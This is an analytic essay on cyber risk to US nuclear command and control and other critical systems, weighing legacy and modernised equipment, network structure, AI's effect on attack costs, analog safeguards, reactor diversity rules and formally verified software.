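The tests may have overstated or understated the danger. Some program officials complained that the testers had more access and information than a real enemy would. Test organisations answered that a real enemy would have more time and money. One team had 41 hours with its target, while a hostile government might spend years. The teams also looked for the easiest way in rather than every flaw, and generally left out industrial controllers and counterfeit parts.

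Borja quotes one set of Pentagon tests on systems that were several decades old and widely believed to be safe from modern attacks. The testers found later technology updates that were not part of the original design or security plan and could give an attacker a way in.

This is the most direct public evidence against the claim that age protects a system, but the testers called their assessments preliminary and published few details. They also traced the problem to the updates, so the original equipment may have been as safe as people believed. The finding supports Borja's warning about later additions and Lin's argument about added functions equally well. The distinction between original equipment and updates may not matter much in practice, because few systems stay in service for decades without additions, and SACCS received new storage.

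The Defense Science Board found that officials had not checked nuclear systems enough to be confident they were secure against cyberattack. President Obama ordered a review of the land-based missiles' cyber vulnerabilities in 2010, and its conclusions remain secret. In 2013, the board reported that nobody had yet done a full cyber inspection of the rest of the nuclear arsenal. In 2017, it called for a program to certify the nuclear forces and NC3 against cyberattack, including attacks through suppliers and insiders, and for a yearly assessment of how well they could withstand the most capable attackers.

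The board found that inspections were missing, which shows that confidence in the old systems was premature, not that the systems were weak. Newer equipment had the same problem. According to Borja, documents released in 2016 showed that testers had never completed a full attempt to break into the infrared warning satellites' system.

Information systems researchers Min-Seok Pang and Hüseyin Tanriverdi compared US federal agencies statistically and found that those spending a larger share of their technology budgets on new systems, rather than on maintaining old ones, tended to report fewer security incidents. This contradicts the idea that old systems are generally safer.

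But the comparison is between agencies, not between individual systems. A well-run agency might modernise its computers and also train its staff to avoid attacks, in which case some of the apparent benefit of the new computers would come from the training. The number of reported incidents also depends on how many an agency notices. If old systems are worse at detecting intruders, the figures would make them look safer than they are and understate the advantage of modernising. Most government computers handle office work and connect to other networks, so the result may not apply to a closed system like SACCS.

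A fair test would give the same team equal time to attack an old system and its replacement, with both doing the same job and equally isolated. In his essay, Lin suggests running the old and new command systems side by side for a long period and checking the new system's outputs against the old one's. He proposes this to catch errors, but testers could use the same period to attack both systems.

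### Replacing Minuteman III and NC3

The choice between old and new is most pressing for the land-based missiles. The Air Force first deployed Minuteman III in 1970 and planned to use it for ten years. According to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025), it may now have to keep the missile until 2050, 80 years after the first deployment, because the replacement, Sentinel, is years late.

Its program office thinks this is feasible and says the missile is performing well. Officials are less sure about the electrical equipment on the ground, where small parts such as resistors and capacitors could deteriorate too far. Spare parts for test flights are also limited. In March 2020, the Secretary of Defense allowed the Air Force to fly fewer tests each year to save parts for later ones.

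A worn-out capacitor can block a launch order just as a hacker can, so keeping old equipment to avoid cyberattacks may only replace one threat to the "always" side of the system with another. Fewer test flights also leave the Air Force with less evidence about whether the missiles still work. GAO recommended that the Air Force write a plan for managing the risks of the changeover, including the risks of keeping Minuteman III, and the Air Force agreed.

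Sentinel, by contrast, will depend heavily on software that the Air Force and its contractor had not finished designing by February 2026, when GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) came out. The Air Force expected the first flight in March 2028, about four years later than originally planned, and estimated that the program would cost at least $141 billion.

These delays could help or harm security. The Air Force is reconsidering what Sentinel has to do, so it could drop functions it does not need, as Lin recommends. GAO's 2018 review found that designing security in from the beginning is cheaper and easier than adding it later. But Lin warns that software developers usually put delivery dates ahead of security, and a program that is years late will be under pressure to save time.

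New weapons can also contain old technology. The Pentagon's major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), so a weapon may enter service with software and components that its designers chose more than a decade earlier. If commercial companies supplied those components, attackers will have had as long to study them in other products.

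The Air Force will also have to run Minuteman III and Sentinel at the same time during the changeover. GAO warned in 2018 that an old system can endanger a new one that connects to it or depends on it to work. A careful design would therefore not be enough to secure Sentinel if the missile system shared a poorly protected link with older equipment.

NC3 faces a similar choice. In 2019, General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, said that the existing system was reliable but that its ability to function would be in question in about a decade. In September 2025, Major General Brandon Parker, the command's director of global operations, said that the new version would include cybersecurity, automation, machine learning and AI to help its operators (Vergun, 2025, *War Department continues nuclear modernization*). The cybersecurity should make the system safer, but the automation and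 AI are the kind of added functions that Lin worries about.

The government may also find it harder to catch mistakes in these programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's test office has lost staff since May 2025, which GAO found limits how thoroughly the office can oversee weapon testing. In July 2026, GAO again recommended that the Navy tell its programs how to write cybersecurity requirements into contracts, along with ways to check that contractors have met them. These are among the basic steps that the tested weapons in the 2018 review had lacked.

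### How AI changes the protection of obscurity

Much of the case for old systems is that few people can write an attack for a 1970s computer, and those who can are expensive to hire. AI could weaken that case by making their expertise cheap.

An AI model might learn an old assembly language from manuals, but an attacker using it would still need a way to reach the target and some knowledge of what is running there.

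The following table illustrates why this matters with invented numbers, on the assumption that AI cuts the cost of expertise by 99 percent and leaves the cost of access unchanged.

| Target | Expertise | Access and a copy of the software | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common office network, without AI | $2 million | $50,000 | $2.05 million |
| Common office network, with AI | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
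| Rare isolated system, without AI | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| Rare isolated system, with AI | $50,000 | $10 million | $10.05 million |

In this example, the cost of attacking the office network falls by about 97 percent, while the cost of attacking the old, isolated system falls by only a third. The old system loses nearly all the protection that came from its obscure technology but keeps the protection of its isolation and secrecy. An old system that is obscure but easy to reach, such as a forgotten industrial controller on the internet, would lose far more of its protection.

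Attackers may also find it harder to practise on a rare system. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to affect hacking early because computers can easily generate training data, including by letting AI systems practise against themselves. This approach works well for common software, which anyone can copy. For SACCS, an attacker would first have to build an accurate imitation, and mistakes in it could make the real attack fail.

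### Slow repairs and better defences

AI may also make slow repairs more dangerous. When a software company publishes a repair, or patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then try to exploit that flaw before owners install the patch.

Officials from one weapon program told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Their caution was reasonable, because a patch problem that would be a nuisance in an email system could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile.

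Suppose attackers need 60 days to turn a published patch into a working attack, and the system's owner needs 90 days to install it. The system is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the exposure rises to 88 days. An owner who installs the patch in 21 days goes from no exposure to 19 days.

The danger that attackers will study published patches and exploit systems that haven't installed them may be greater for new military systems than for very old ones. Nobody publishes patches for the custom software in SACCS, so attackers have none to study. Modern systems often use commercial components, which Borja says need more frequent updates, but the military still has to schedule those updates around its missions. A nuclear system that runs commercial software on a military maintenance schedule could therefore have publicly known flaws that stay unpatched for a long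 time.

Defenders can use AI too. Lohn examined nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others, with no single answer overall. Two of the defenders' advantages are that they choose how to build their networks and can watch what happens inside them, while an attacker usually begins knowing little about either.

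AI could help defenders use these advantages better. The owner of an old system can give a model the complete software and ask it to look for flaws, or to explain code whose programmers retired long ago. In several of the tests that GAO reviewed, the computers recorded the intruders' activity, but nobody read the records. A model could read them continuously, although it would have to raise fewer false alarms than the warning light that was always red.

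Cheap AI testers could also examine the systems that human teams have never had time to test. If each attempt cost $500, for example, a thousand attempts on one system would cost $500,000. The Pentagon would need to run the attempts on copies, because even simple scans in earlier tests shut down parts of some weapons, and a team had to stop one test for safety reasons. Building an accurate copy of a 50-year-old system may cost far more than running the AI.

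Once testers find flaws, someone has to repair them. In one test GAO reviewed, the program's staff had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and the new team used the same flaws to take control again. Program officials said that they had worked out a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place.

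## How network structure changes the damage an attack can do

Lin attributes the old nuclear command system's security mainly to its dedicated links and few outside connections. But in a network with few links, messages have no other route when a link fails. The same attack can therefore do very different damage to two networks that link the same computers differently, and some networks survive attacks that would disable a simpler system.

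### How many parts a network can lose

Network scientists call the machines or sites in a network nodes and the connections between them links. A node with many links is a hub. Suppose that 21 command posts form a star, with 20 of them linked only to a hub in the middle. If one post breaks down at random, there is a 20 in 21 chance that the others can still communicate. An attacker who knows the layout will choose the hub and cut off the other 20 from each other. If the posts form a ring instead, each linked to two neighbours, an attacker has to destroy at least two posts to separate the rest.

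Percolation theory deals with how many parts a network can lose before it breaks up into small groups. In a large network whose links join random pairs of nodes, a message spreads widely only if each surviving node can pass it on to more than one other survivor on average. If nodes have four links on average and half the nodes fail, each survivor still has about two working links, and most survivors stay connected. If three-quarters fail, the average drops to one and the network breaks up. A network with an average of *k* links per node breaks up when a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of its nodes has failed, which is half for two links and 90 percent for ten. Baran saw a similar sudden collapse in his 1964 simulations.

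These figures are based on the assumption that nodes are lost at random and fail independently. But attackers choose their targets, and if every node runs the same software, one exploit may disable them all, however widely they are spread out.

### Four paths and one shared part

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president can send an order by four paths and that an attack has a 30 percent chance of cutting each one. If the paths fail independently, the chance of losing all four is 0.3⁴, or 0.81 percent. With only one path, the order would fail to arrive 30 percent of the time, so the larger network is much safer.

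Now suppose all four paths depend on one shared component, such as an encryption device, that fails 5 percent of the time. The order is lost if the component fails, or if it works but all four paths fail. The probability of losing the order is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0081, or about 0.058, which is about seven times what it was without the shared component. Adding a fifth path would lower it only to about 0.052, while reducing the component's failure rate to 1 percent would lower it to about 0.018.

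Extra paths also make forgery easier, because a forged order needs only one path to accept it, just as a genuine order needs only one path to work. If each path had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a forgery, four independent paths would have a combined chance of about 4 in 1,000. Redundancy therefore helps meet the "always" requirement of nuclear command, that genuine orders get through, but can weaken the "never" requirement, that weapons are not used without authorization.

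### The failure at F.E. Warren

Both problems appeared on 23 October 2010, when a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with its missiles. Buried cables connected the squadron's five launch control centers to its 50 missiles. Each center normally controlled ten missiles, but any center could take over all 50. If each center had an independent 1 percent chance of failing (another invented figure), the chance of all five failing together would be 1 in 10 billion.

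But the five centers depended on one another because they shared a channel and took turns using it to check on the missiles. Shortly before 2 a.m., one center began transmitting out of turn, and its messages collided with the others'. An Air Force spokesman compared the result to 50 people trying to speak at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

A maintenance worker had installed a new circuit card in the faulty center's computer about ten hours earlier. *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* (Burns, 2013) reports that investigators found the card an eighth of an inch short of being fully seated. Crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem, and they moved control of all 50 missiles to a single center. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause* quotes the head of Global Strike Command as saying that normal communications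 returned once the faulty center was shut down. The backups worked only after that shutdown because the faulty center had been blocking them.

The centers normally send continuous signals that block launch commands from the backup aircraft, but they could not do so during the failure. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in TIME's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that a missile receiving an unauthorised command would have waited about 30 minutes for a crew to cancel it, then launched. Security teams could not have reached all 50 silos in that time to insert safety pins. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that they checked the sites by camera, but that inspecting them in person took several hours.

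Blair called this a remote, worst-case scenario because an attacker would also have needed closely guarded unlock codes. The Air Force said there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch. The codes do make such a launch very unlikely, but for most of an hour the missiles depended on them more than their designers intended.

The Air Force had already lost the ability to monitor a whole squadron twice in 1998, according to records described in VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*. Investigators recommended changes at the time, but the Air Force never made some of them. One recommendation was to check that the circuit cards were level by laying a straightedge across them after replacing any. The 2010 investigators wrote that this "may have prevented the situation completely." Borja reports that in 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million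 on equipment to detect jamming of the channel and keep the cards in place, along with new software.

The loose card was in a digital computer, although VICE News describes the missile system as "hardwired and analog." The network was old and closed, but one faulty machine still silenced the other four. The failure is strong evidence that a closed network can have a hidden common cause of failure.

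The accident is much weaker evidence about attackers. The Air Force found no sign of tampering, and anyone able to loosen the card by hand would already have been inside a guarded launch center. A hacker might be able to make a center transmit out of turn, but the accident does not show how the hacker would get in. Red Domino, the secret review ordered by President Obama, might settle the question. Blair wrote that it found the missiles vulnerable to a disabling cyberattack, but Robert Morris, a retired colonel who co-wrote the review, told VICE News that "everything came back clean."

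### Schneider's four kinds of network

Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that researchers have mostly ignored network structure when asking whether hacking makes nuclear war more likely. Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, considers three ways nuclear weapons might be used. In deliberate escalation, a government uses them as part of its strategy, for example to win by striking first. In inadvertent escalation, a conventional war becomes nuclear although neither side planned it, perhaps because one side mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. Accidental use happens without any decision to use nuclear weapons, and might follow a misunderstood order or a failed safety mechanism.

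Schneider then asks how centralised the network is and whether it is entangled, meaning that nuclear and conventional missions share its sensors, links or command posts.

| | Few large hubs, limited paths | Many small nodes, multiple paths |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| Separate | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

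A government planning a first strike needs to be confident that its victim cannot retaliate. It can be most confident when the victim's nuclear network has a few vital hubs and is separate from everything else, because it then knows what it is attacking and can expect the damage to last.

Entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share command and control systems, makes the effects of an attack harder to predict. It also makes a hub a valuable target in a conventional war, so an attacker trying to win a battle might disable part of the nuclear system. Spreading the work over many small nodes makes each one a poor target, but it also makes the system so complicated that its owners may not foresee how a fault in one part will affect the rest.

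Schneider applies this to three parts of a nuclear arsenal. Launch warning once relied on a few satellites, most of which had no conventional mission. Today, many more sensors contribute, so losing one matters less. Computers can also compare readings and reject one that does not fit. But the readings are combined in a small number of processing centers and cloud databases, which are new hubs.

The United States and Russia have fewer missiles, bombers and submarines than they did in the Cold War, so each loss matters more. A hacker would usually need a different exploit for each type of weapon, unless many types share a part, such as a computer chip or a satellite navigation system. Schneider thinks sabotaging such parts before they are installed would be the most dangerous attack on weapons, and the most difficult, because it would take years of preparation.

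Governments keep the number of command posts small because they want very few people to be able to order a launch. Losing these posts could disable the whole system, but they are difficult to hack. An attacker would need to gain physical access to cables on the victim's territory or intercept encrypted radio or satellite signals. Schneider considers land cables the most secure of these links, though commanders can use them only from fixed places.

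Schneider considers building several overlapping hubs the safest remedy. Governments can instead protect the few hubs they have, which costs less but relies on defenders always keeping attackers out.

### Why corrupted data may be worse than destroyed equipment

If hackers cut the power to a warning center, its staff will notice and can start a generator. But false data can mislead them while everything seems to work. If they discover that some of the data are false, they may stop trusting the rest, including accurate warnings. Schneider expects this loss of trust to be worse where complicated software combines the data, because operators who do not understand its methods cannot tell which results are still reliable.

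Hubs can make the attacker's job easier. Suppose a center compares reports from nine radars and accepts what the majority report. An attacker outside the center has to falsify at least five radars, but one who gets into the center's computer only has to falsify the final result.

Schneider ranks corrupted data as the greatest danger, but also calls command posts the most dangerous vulnerabilities. The two claims are compatible if only the first accounts for how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling the command posts, and that success leads to nuclear use 10 percent of the time. The risk of nuclear use is then 1 in 100,000. If the attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of corrupting warning data, and this leads to nuclear use 1 percent of the time, the risk is 1 in 10,000, ten times as high.

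The ranking depends on these guesses. If false data led to nuclear use only 0.1 percent of the time, the two risks would be equal. Schneider concedes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, so the true figure could be low. However, a government that fears hacking might put its forces on alert or let junior commanders launch weapons, and either would leave less room for caution.

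### Entanglement

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace developed much of the argument about entanglement. In a passage quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*, he writes that until the mid-1980s the United States used its early-warning satellites only to detect nuclear-armed missiles. They now support conventional operations too. China or Russia would therefore have strong reasons to attack them in a conventional war, and even a limited attack could make it harder for the United States to detect an incoming nuclear strike.

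Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these "incidental attacks" and expects the danger to grow. Conventional weapons and hacking tools are improving, and nuclear command increasingly relies on shared equipment. The United States has also cut spare equipment since the Cold War to save money. American, Chinese and Russian war plans all envisage attacks on an enemy's command systems.

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war. The victim might fear losing its nuclear weapons unless it used them quickly. It might also mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. Or the United States might worry that it was about to lose its chance to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they were launched. Acton later clarified that any attempt to destroy them would almost certainly fail, but that leaders might not realise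 this.

Spying by hacking can look like an attack. A government that finds an intruder in its warning computers may not know whether the intruder wants to read the data or disable the system. An intrusion that does no damage could therefore make a crisis worse.

Acton's simplest remedy is to make military planners aware of these dangers and put a senior official in charge of reducing them. Governments could also agree not to hack command systems, or not to test anti-satellite weapons at the high altitudes where the most important warning and communication satellites orbit. Acton expects both agreements to be very hard to define and carry out.

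### Connecting NC3 to the joint command network

The Pentagon is also trying to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all its services and those of its allies, an effort it calls Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Integrating NC3 is one of the five main lines of work in the strategy behind this effort (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

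Admiral Richard told senators that a "great extent" of overlap between nuclear and other systems was necessary. He said of full separation, "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that," according to C4ISRNET. But Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara recalled that the nuclear system was "completely separate" when he was a lieutenant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The history partly supports both men. Early-warning satellites once had only a nuclear mission, but in the 1950s the Air Force planned to send launch orders over the commercial telephone network.

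The joint network's effect on security will depend on its design. More independent paths for launch orders could make them harder to block, but if nuclear and conventional data share a few computing centers, NC3 would move into the part of Schneider's table with the highest chance of inadvertent use. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) warns that the Pentagon must not let other modernisation goals weaken nuclear safety and control, and that too many organisations share responsibility for NC3. Acton was more sceptical, telling VICE News in 2017 that it was unclear whether any advantage of networking nuclear weapons could outweigh the "huge disadvantages."

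### Testing Schneider's hypotheses

The claims about how networks break are the best supported. Percolation theory and Baran's simulations show that extra links help a network survive random losses, and the F.E. Warren incident shows that several backups can fail together if they share a channel. Schneider goes further and claims that dispersed networks are also the most resilient to deliberate attack. This is plausible if the nodes differ from one another, but results about random losses do not prove it.

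Schneider's hypotheses about nuclear use are inferences from how nuclear forces are built and what attackers would want. No government has used nuclear weapons since 1945, so there are no cases to sort into the table's four boxes.

F.E. Warren fits the table awkwardly. Its missile network was largely separate from conventional forces and depended on a shared channel, which puts it in the box where Schneider considers deliberate nuclear use most likely, but the incident there was an accident. This does not refute the hypothesis, which is about nuclear use rather than breakdowns, but it shows that serious accidents can also happen in small, separate networks.

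The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support part of the argument about corrupted data, since they set off real military preparations. But officers could catch those errors by checking other sensors, and an attacker might have falsified that data too.

Schneider cites studies of real cyber operations, wargames and survey experiments that found no link between hacking and more violent crises. Some scholars even think that shared civilian and military systems encourage restraint. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary cyber operations, though, and leaders might react differently to an intruder in their nuclear command system. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examined the views of Chinese and American leaders and how their governments organise for cyber conflict. It concluded that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis between the two countries "cannot be dismissed," but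 did not estimate how likely it is.

A wargame could test Schneider's table more directly. Researchers could give different teams the same crisis and the same cyberattack, but vary whether each team's command network is centralised or dispersed, and whether it is separate or entangled. If the table is right, the teams with separate, centralised networks should face the most deliberate first strikes.

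## Keeping a non-digital safeguard, or writing software that can be proved correct

Engineers have two main ways to stop a hacked or faulty computer from causing a disaster. They can put a safeguard outside the computer's control, such as a mechanical trip, a hard-wired circuit or a person with a switch. Or they can write the software and prove mathematically that it does only what it should. Each approach covers some of the other's weaknesses.

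### Giving up some functions on purpose

Richard Danzig, Navy secretary under President Clinton, argued in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) that computers are insecure for the same reasons they are useful. They obey instructions, so a small change to the instructions can subvert them. They gather data in one place, where a thief can take it all at once.

Danzig therefore wanted the government to give up some of the benefits of computers in the systems that national security depends on. His executive summary, reprinted in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, suggests removing functions so that fewer flaws remain, adding people and other non-digital checks, using several different digital systems side by side, and designing systems to fail gradually. He also proposed, as a minimum standard, that weaknesses in computers should never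 be likely to leave the United States unwilling to make a decision fundamental to its security, or unable to act on one.

He made a narrower case for analog equipment in an interview with Walsh (2015), published as *Danzig*. He wanted analog parts in systems that run physical machinery, where they could show operators what was really happening even if an attacker controlled the computers, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. He said these parts would not keep intruders out, and he would not generally use them to protect secrets.

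Danzig counted a human as a possible analog component. For example, a computer might issue new passwords automatically but wait for a person's approval if requests suddenly rose to ten times the normal number. He conceded that a determined attacker with large resources could get around all these measures, though the attack would be harder and perhaps easier to notice.

### Starting from the worst physical outcome

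Analog safeguards cost money, so an owner has to decide what to protect. Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the Aurora generator test, developed a method for this called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. One of the laboratory's directors described the method's four steps to a Senate committee (Tudor, 2017).

A city's water supply shows how the steps might work. The engineers first choose the outcomes they cannot allow, such as the destruction of the main pumps, which could leave people without water for weeks. They then list every digital device connected to the pumps, and the people and suppliers who have access. Next, they work out how a capable attacker could use those connections to wreck a pump. Finally, they change the system so that the attack cannot wreck it. For instance, they could install Tim Roxey's hard-wired box to block the kind of switching that destroyed the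 Aurora generator.

The engineers do not have to find every flaw in the software, because the last step assumes the attacker has already taken control of it. Andy Bochman of the laboratory agreed with Buntz (2018), in *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due*, that hard-wired vibration sensors might have partly thwarted Stuxnet, which could falsify the speed shown on a screen but could not stop the rotors from shaking.

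The laboratory had finished a first trial with a large American electricity company by October 2017. Bochman said that the staff closest to the dangerous equipment thought of a solution before the laboratory's experts did, and that some solutions cost nothing. This is encouraging, but finding a solution doesn't show that it would stop an attacker. The method also protects only against disasters that the engineers thought of in the first step.

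### How Ukraine restored power by hand

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of one another, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The US government attributed them to the Russian state in 2021.

The attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They used stolen passwords to reach the control systems, then opened circuit breakers with the companies' own software. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) estimates that they disconnected at least 27 substations and probably more. One company alone reported losing 30.

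The attackers also tried to slow the repairs. They erased computers, flooded a call center with calls, and arranged for some of the companies' backup power supplies to switch off. At the substations, they corrupted the small devices that pass on commands from the control room, so operators could not close the breakers remotely even if they recovered their computers.

The companies sent workers to the substations to operate the switches by hand. One company's substations were disconnected for three hours, and Fairley reports that most of the affected areas had power again within six. But the corrupted devices were beyond repair. Two months later, CISA found that all three companies' operations were still restricted.

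Manual switches kept the blackout short, though they did not prevent it. They worked because the companies still had the switches and people who knew how to use them, and because the attackers had opened breakers without destroying any large equipment, such as a transformer, which manual switching could not have repaired.

A protective box like Roxey's would probably not have helped, because opening a breaker is a normal command that grid operators must be able to give. Robert M. Lee, who took part in the US investigation, supports adding analog devices to protect against attacks like the Aurora test. But he told Power Magazine, in *Senators Renew Push for Return to Analog in Grid Cybersecurity Bill*, that companies would still need other defences against attackers who misuse the control system itself, as they did in Ukraine.

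Manual repair also takes much longer as an attack grows. Suppose a company has 30 crews and each needs an hour to reach and restore a substation. They can restore 30 substations in one hour, but 3,000 would take 100 hours.

### What Congress asked for and what it got

U.S. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch and two colleagues introduced the *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* in June 2016 to study this kind of protection. Risch's office said that the Ukrainian attack had inspired the bill and could have been worse if the country had not relied on manual technology. Under the first draft, the national laboratories would research, develop, test and implement ways, including "analog and non-digital control systems," to isolate the most critical equipment.

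The bill did not pass that year, and the senators introduced it again in 2017 and 2019. By then, its aims were more modest. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), the two-year pilot would evaluate technology and standards with companies that volunteered. The bill authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports, though Congress would have to provide the money separately. It gave the government no power to issue new regulations. Congress passed it as Section 5726 of the defence authorisation act for 2020.

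The Department of Energy set up a task force to carry out the law, with members from 35 organisations. The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) lists what it produced in two years:

- descriptions of 20 types of vulnerability in industrial control systems
- a model layout for the computers that run electricity equipment, with versions for particular uses such as substations
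- a searchable table of more than 75 security standards
- a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which asks engineers to consider attacks from the start of a design

The list does not include an analog device or a field test of one. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* adds that some of the group's work may still have been in draft when the task force finished. The pilot therefore gives almost no evidence on whether analog safeguards work, although newspapers and senators had presented the law as a return to older technology.

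The strategy may still lead companies to install such safeguards, because it encourages engineers to limit the physical damage from an attack. The Department of Energy still lists cyber-informed engineering among its cybersecurity office's capabilities in a plan for 2026 to 2030. But Bochman told Fairley in 2019 that efforts to simplify and isolate equipment had received limited support, because the industry was moving toward more complicated digital controls.

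### Why reactor regulators fear shared failures

Nuclear regulators have thought about non-digital backups for longer than most other regulators. A reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as pressure and temperature and shuts the reactor down if one passes a limit. Designers use several channels so that if one fails, the others can still act. But if all the channels run the same program, one software error can make them all fail at once. Shorthill, Chen and Lawrence (2022), in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, list this risk among the main obstacles to digital controls in nuclear plants.

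Suppose each of two identical digital channels fails once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs it. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million times. But if a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, such as a programming error, that cause disables both channels once in 10,000 times. Independent failures add less than one in a million to this, so nearly all joint failures come from the shared cause.

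| Protection (invented figures) | Chance that everything fails when needed |
|---|---|
| One digital channel | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two identical channels, no shared failures | 1 in 1 million |
| Two identical channels, a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Three identical channels, the same tenth shared by all | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Two identical channels with shared failures, plus an independent analog trip | About 1 in 1 million |

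The analog trip in the last row fails once in 100 times, so it is ten times less reliable than a digital channel. Adding it still makes the whole system about 100 times safer, because it does not share the digital channels' programming error. A third digital channel would share that error, so it adds almost no safety.

Since 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required companies to analyse what would happen if a shared failure disabled a digital protection system. If the failure could disable a safety function, the 1993 policy required a different way of performing that function. The backup had to be unlikely to fail for the same reason, but it could be digital.

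In 2022, the NRC's staff proposed letting companies use risk estimates to decide how much backup they needed (Dorman, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, 2022). In some cases, a company would not have to install an automatic backup that differed from the main system. The commissioners approved the change with some edits (NRC, *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development*, 2023). Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, a company must still analyse each possible shared failure. The NRC also generally expects separate manual controls, although a company may propose an equally safe alternative.

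British regulators were stricter about the EPR, a French-designed reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point in England. Its original design relied on computers for both its main protection system and its backup systems. The regulators objected in 2009, and the designers agreed to add a Non-Computerised Safety System, which uses hard-wired electronics without software and can shut down and cool the reactor if the computerised systems fail. Finland also required a hard-wired backup for its EPR.

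The British position follows from doubts about how reliable any software can be. Regulators there have generally rejected claims that a single computer-based safety system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, because testers cannot run enough realistic trials to show it. A designer who needs a lower failure rate therefore has to add a different kind of system.

### When the failures are deliberate

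An attacker makes these calculations much less useful. The figure of one in 10,000 describes how often a programming error causes a failure by chance. Someone who has found the error and can reach the computers can make both channels fail every time. In the example, the reactor would then depend entirely on the analog trip, and the chance of disaster would be one in 100.

Even that figure holds only if the trip fails at random. Suppose technicians take the trip out of service for 12 hours a year. A random fault has only about a 0.14 percent chance of falling in those hours, but an attacker who has read the maintenance schedule can wait for them. The attacker might also cause damage that the trip does not measure, or bribe the technician who adjusts it.

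The NRC's review guidance on diverse backups is meant to address shared failures caused by hidden design defects, and the agency has separate rules for cyberattacks. A backup that uses different technology is still a serious obstacle to an attacker, who must find a second way in. If the backup has no software or network connection, the attacker would probably have to send somebody to the plant.

### What a formal proof covers

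Supporters of verified software prefer removing programming errors to installing equipment that protects against their effects. They write a specification, which is an exact mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the program always meets it. A separate program checks every step of the proof.

A small program might receive a requested speed limit for a turbine and be required never to pass on a limit above 3,300 revolutions per minute. If the request is a 64-bit number, it has about 18 billion billion possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A proof needs only two cases. If the request is above 3,300, the program passes on 3,300. Otherwise, it passes on the request, which is already 3,300 or less. These cases cover every possible request, including any an attacker might invent.

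The best-known verified program is seL4, which researchers in Australia finished proving correct in 2009. It is a kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. An attacker who takes over a kernel usually controls the whole machine. Most kernels contain millions of lines of code, but seL4 had only about 8,700 lines of C code.

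The researchers proved that this code always follows its specification. This rules out the kind of memory error that starts most of the weird machines Dullien describes. Later proofs showed that the kernel can keep one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. The team also extended the proof to the machine code on some processors, so users did not have to trust the software that translates C into machine instructions.

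The proof exposed 144 bugs that testing had missed, which suggests that ordinary testing would have left many flaws in even a small, careful program. But the proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years, including the development of new tools. The team therefore verified only about 435 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, the F-35's 8 million lines would take more than 18,000 person-years. The team estimated that it could repeat the proof in about six person-years, but even this would be far too slow for most large systems.

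### Attacking a verified helicopter

From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which tested whether a small amount of verified code could protect a much larger system. The program hired professional hackers to attack the results.

The hackers easily took control of an ordinary four-rotor drone. Researchers then rewrote its software in programming languages that rule out many common mistakes, and they proved some important parts correct. The hackers were given the source code and six weeks to attack the new version, but they could not take it over.

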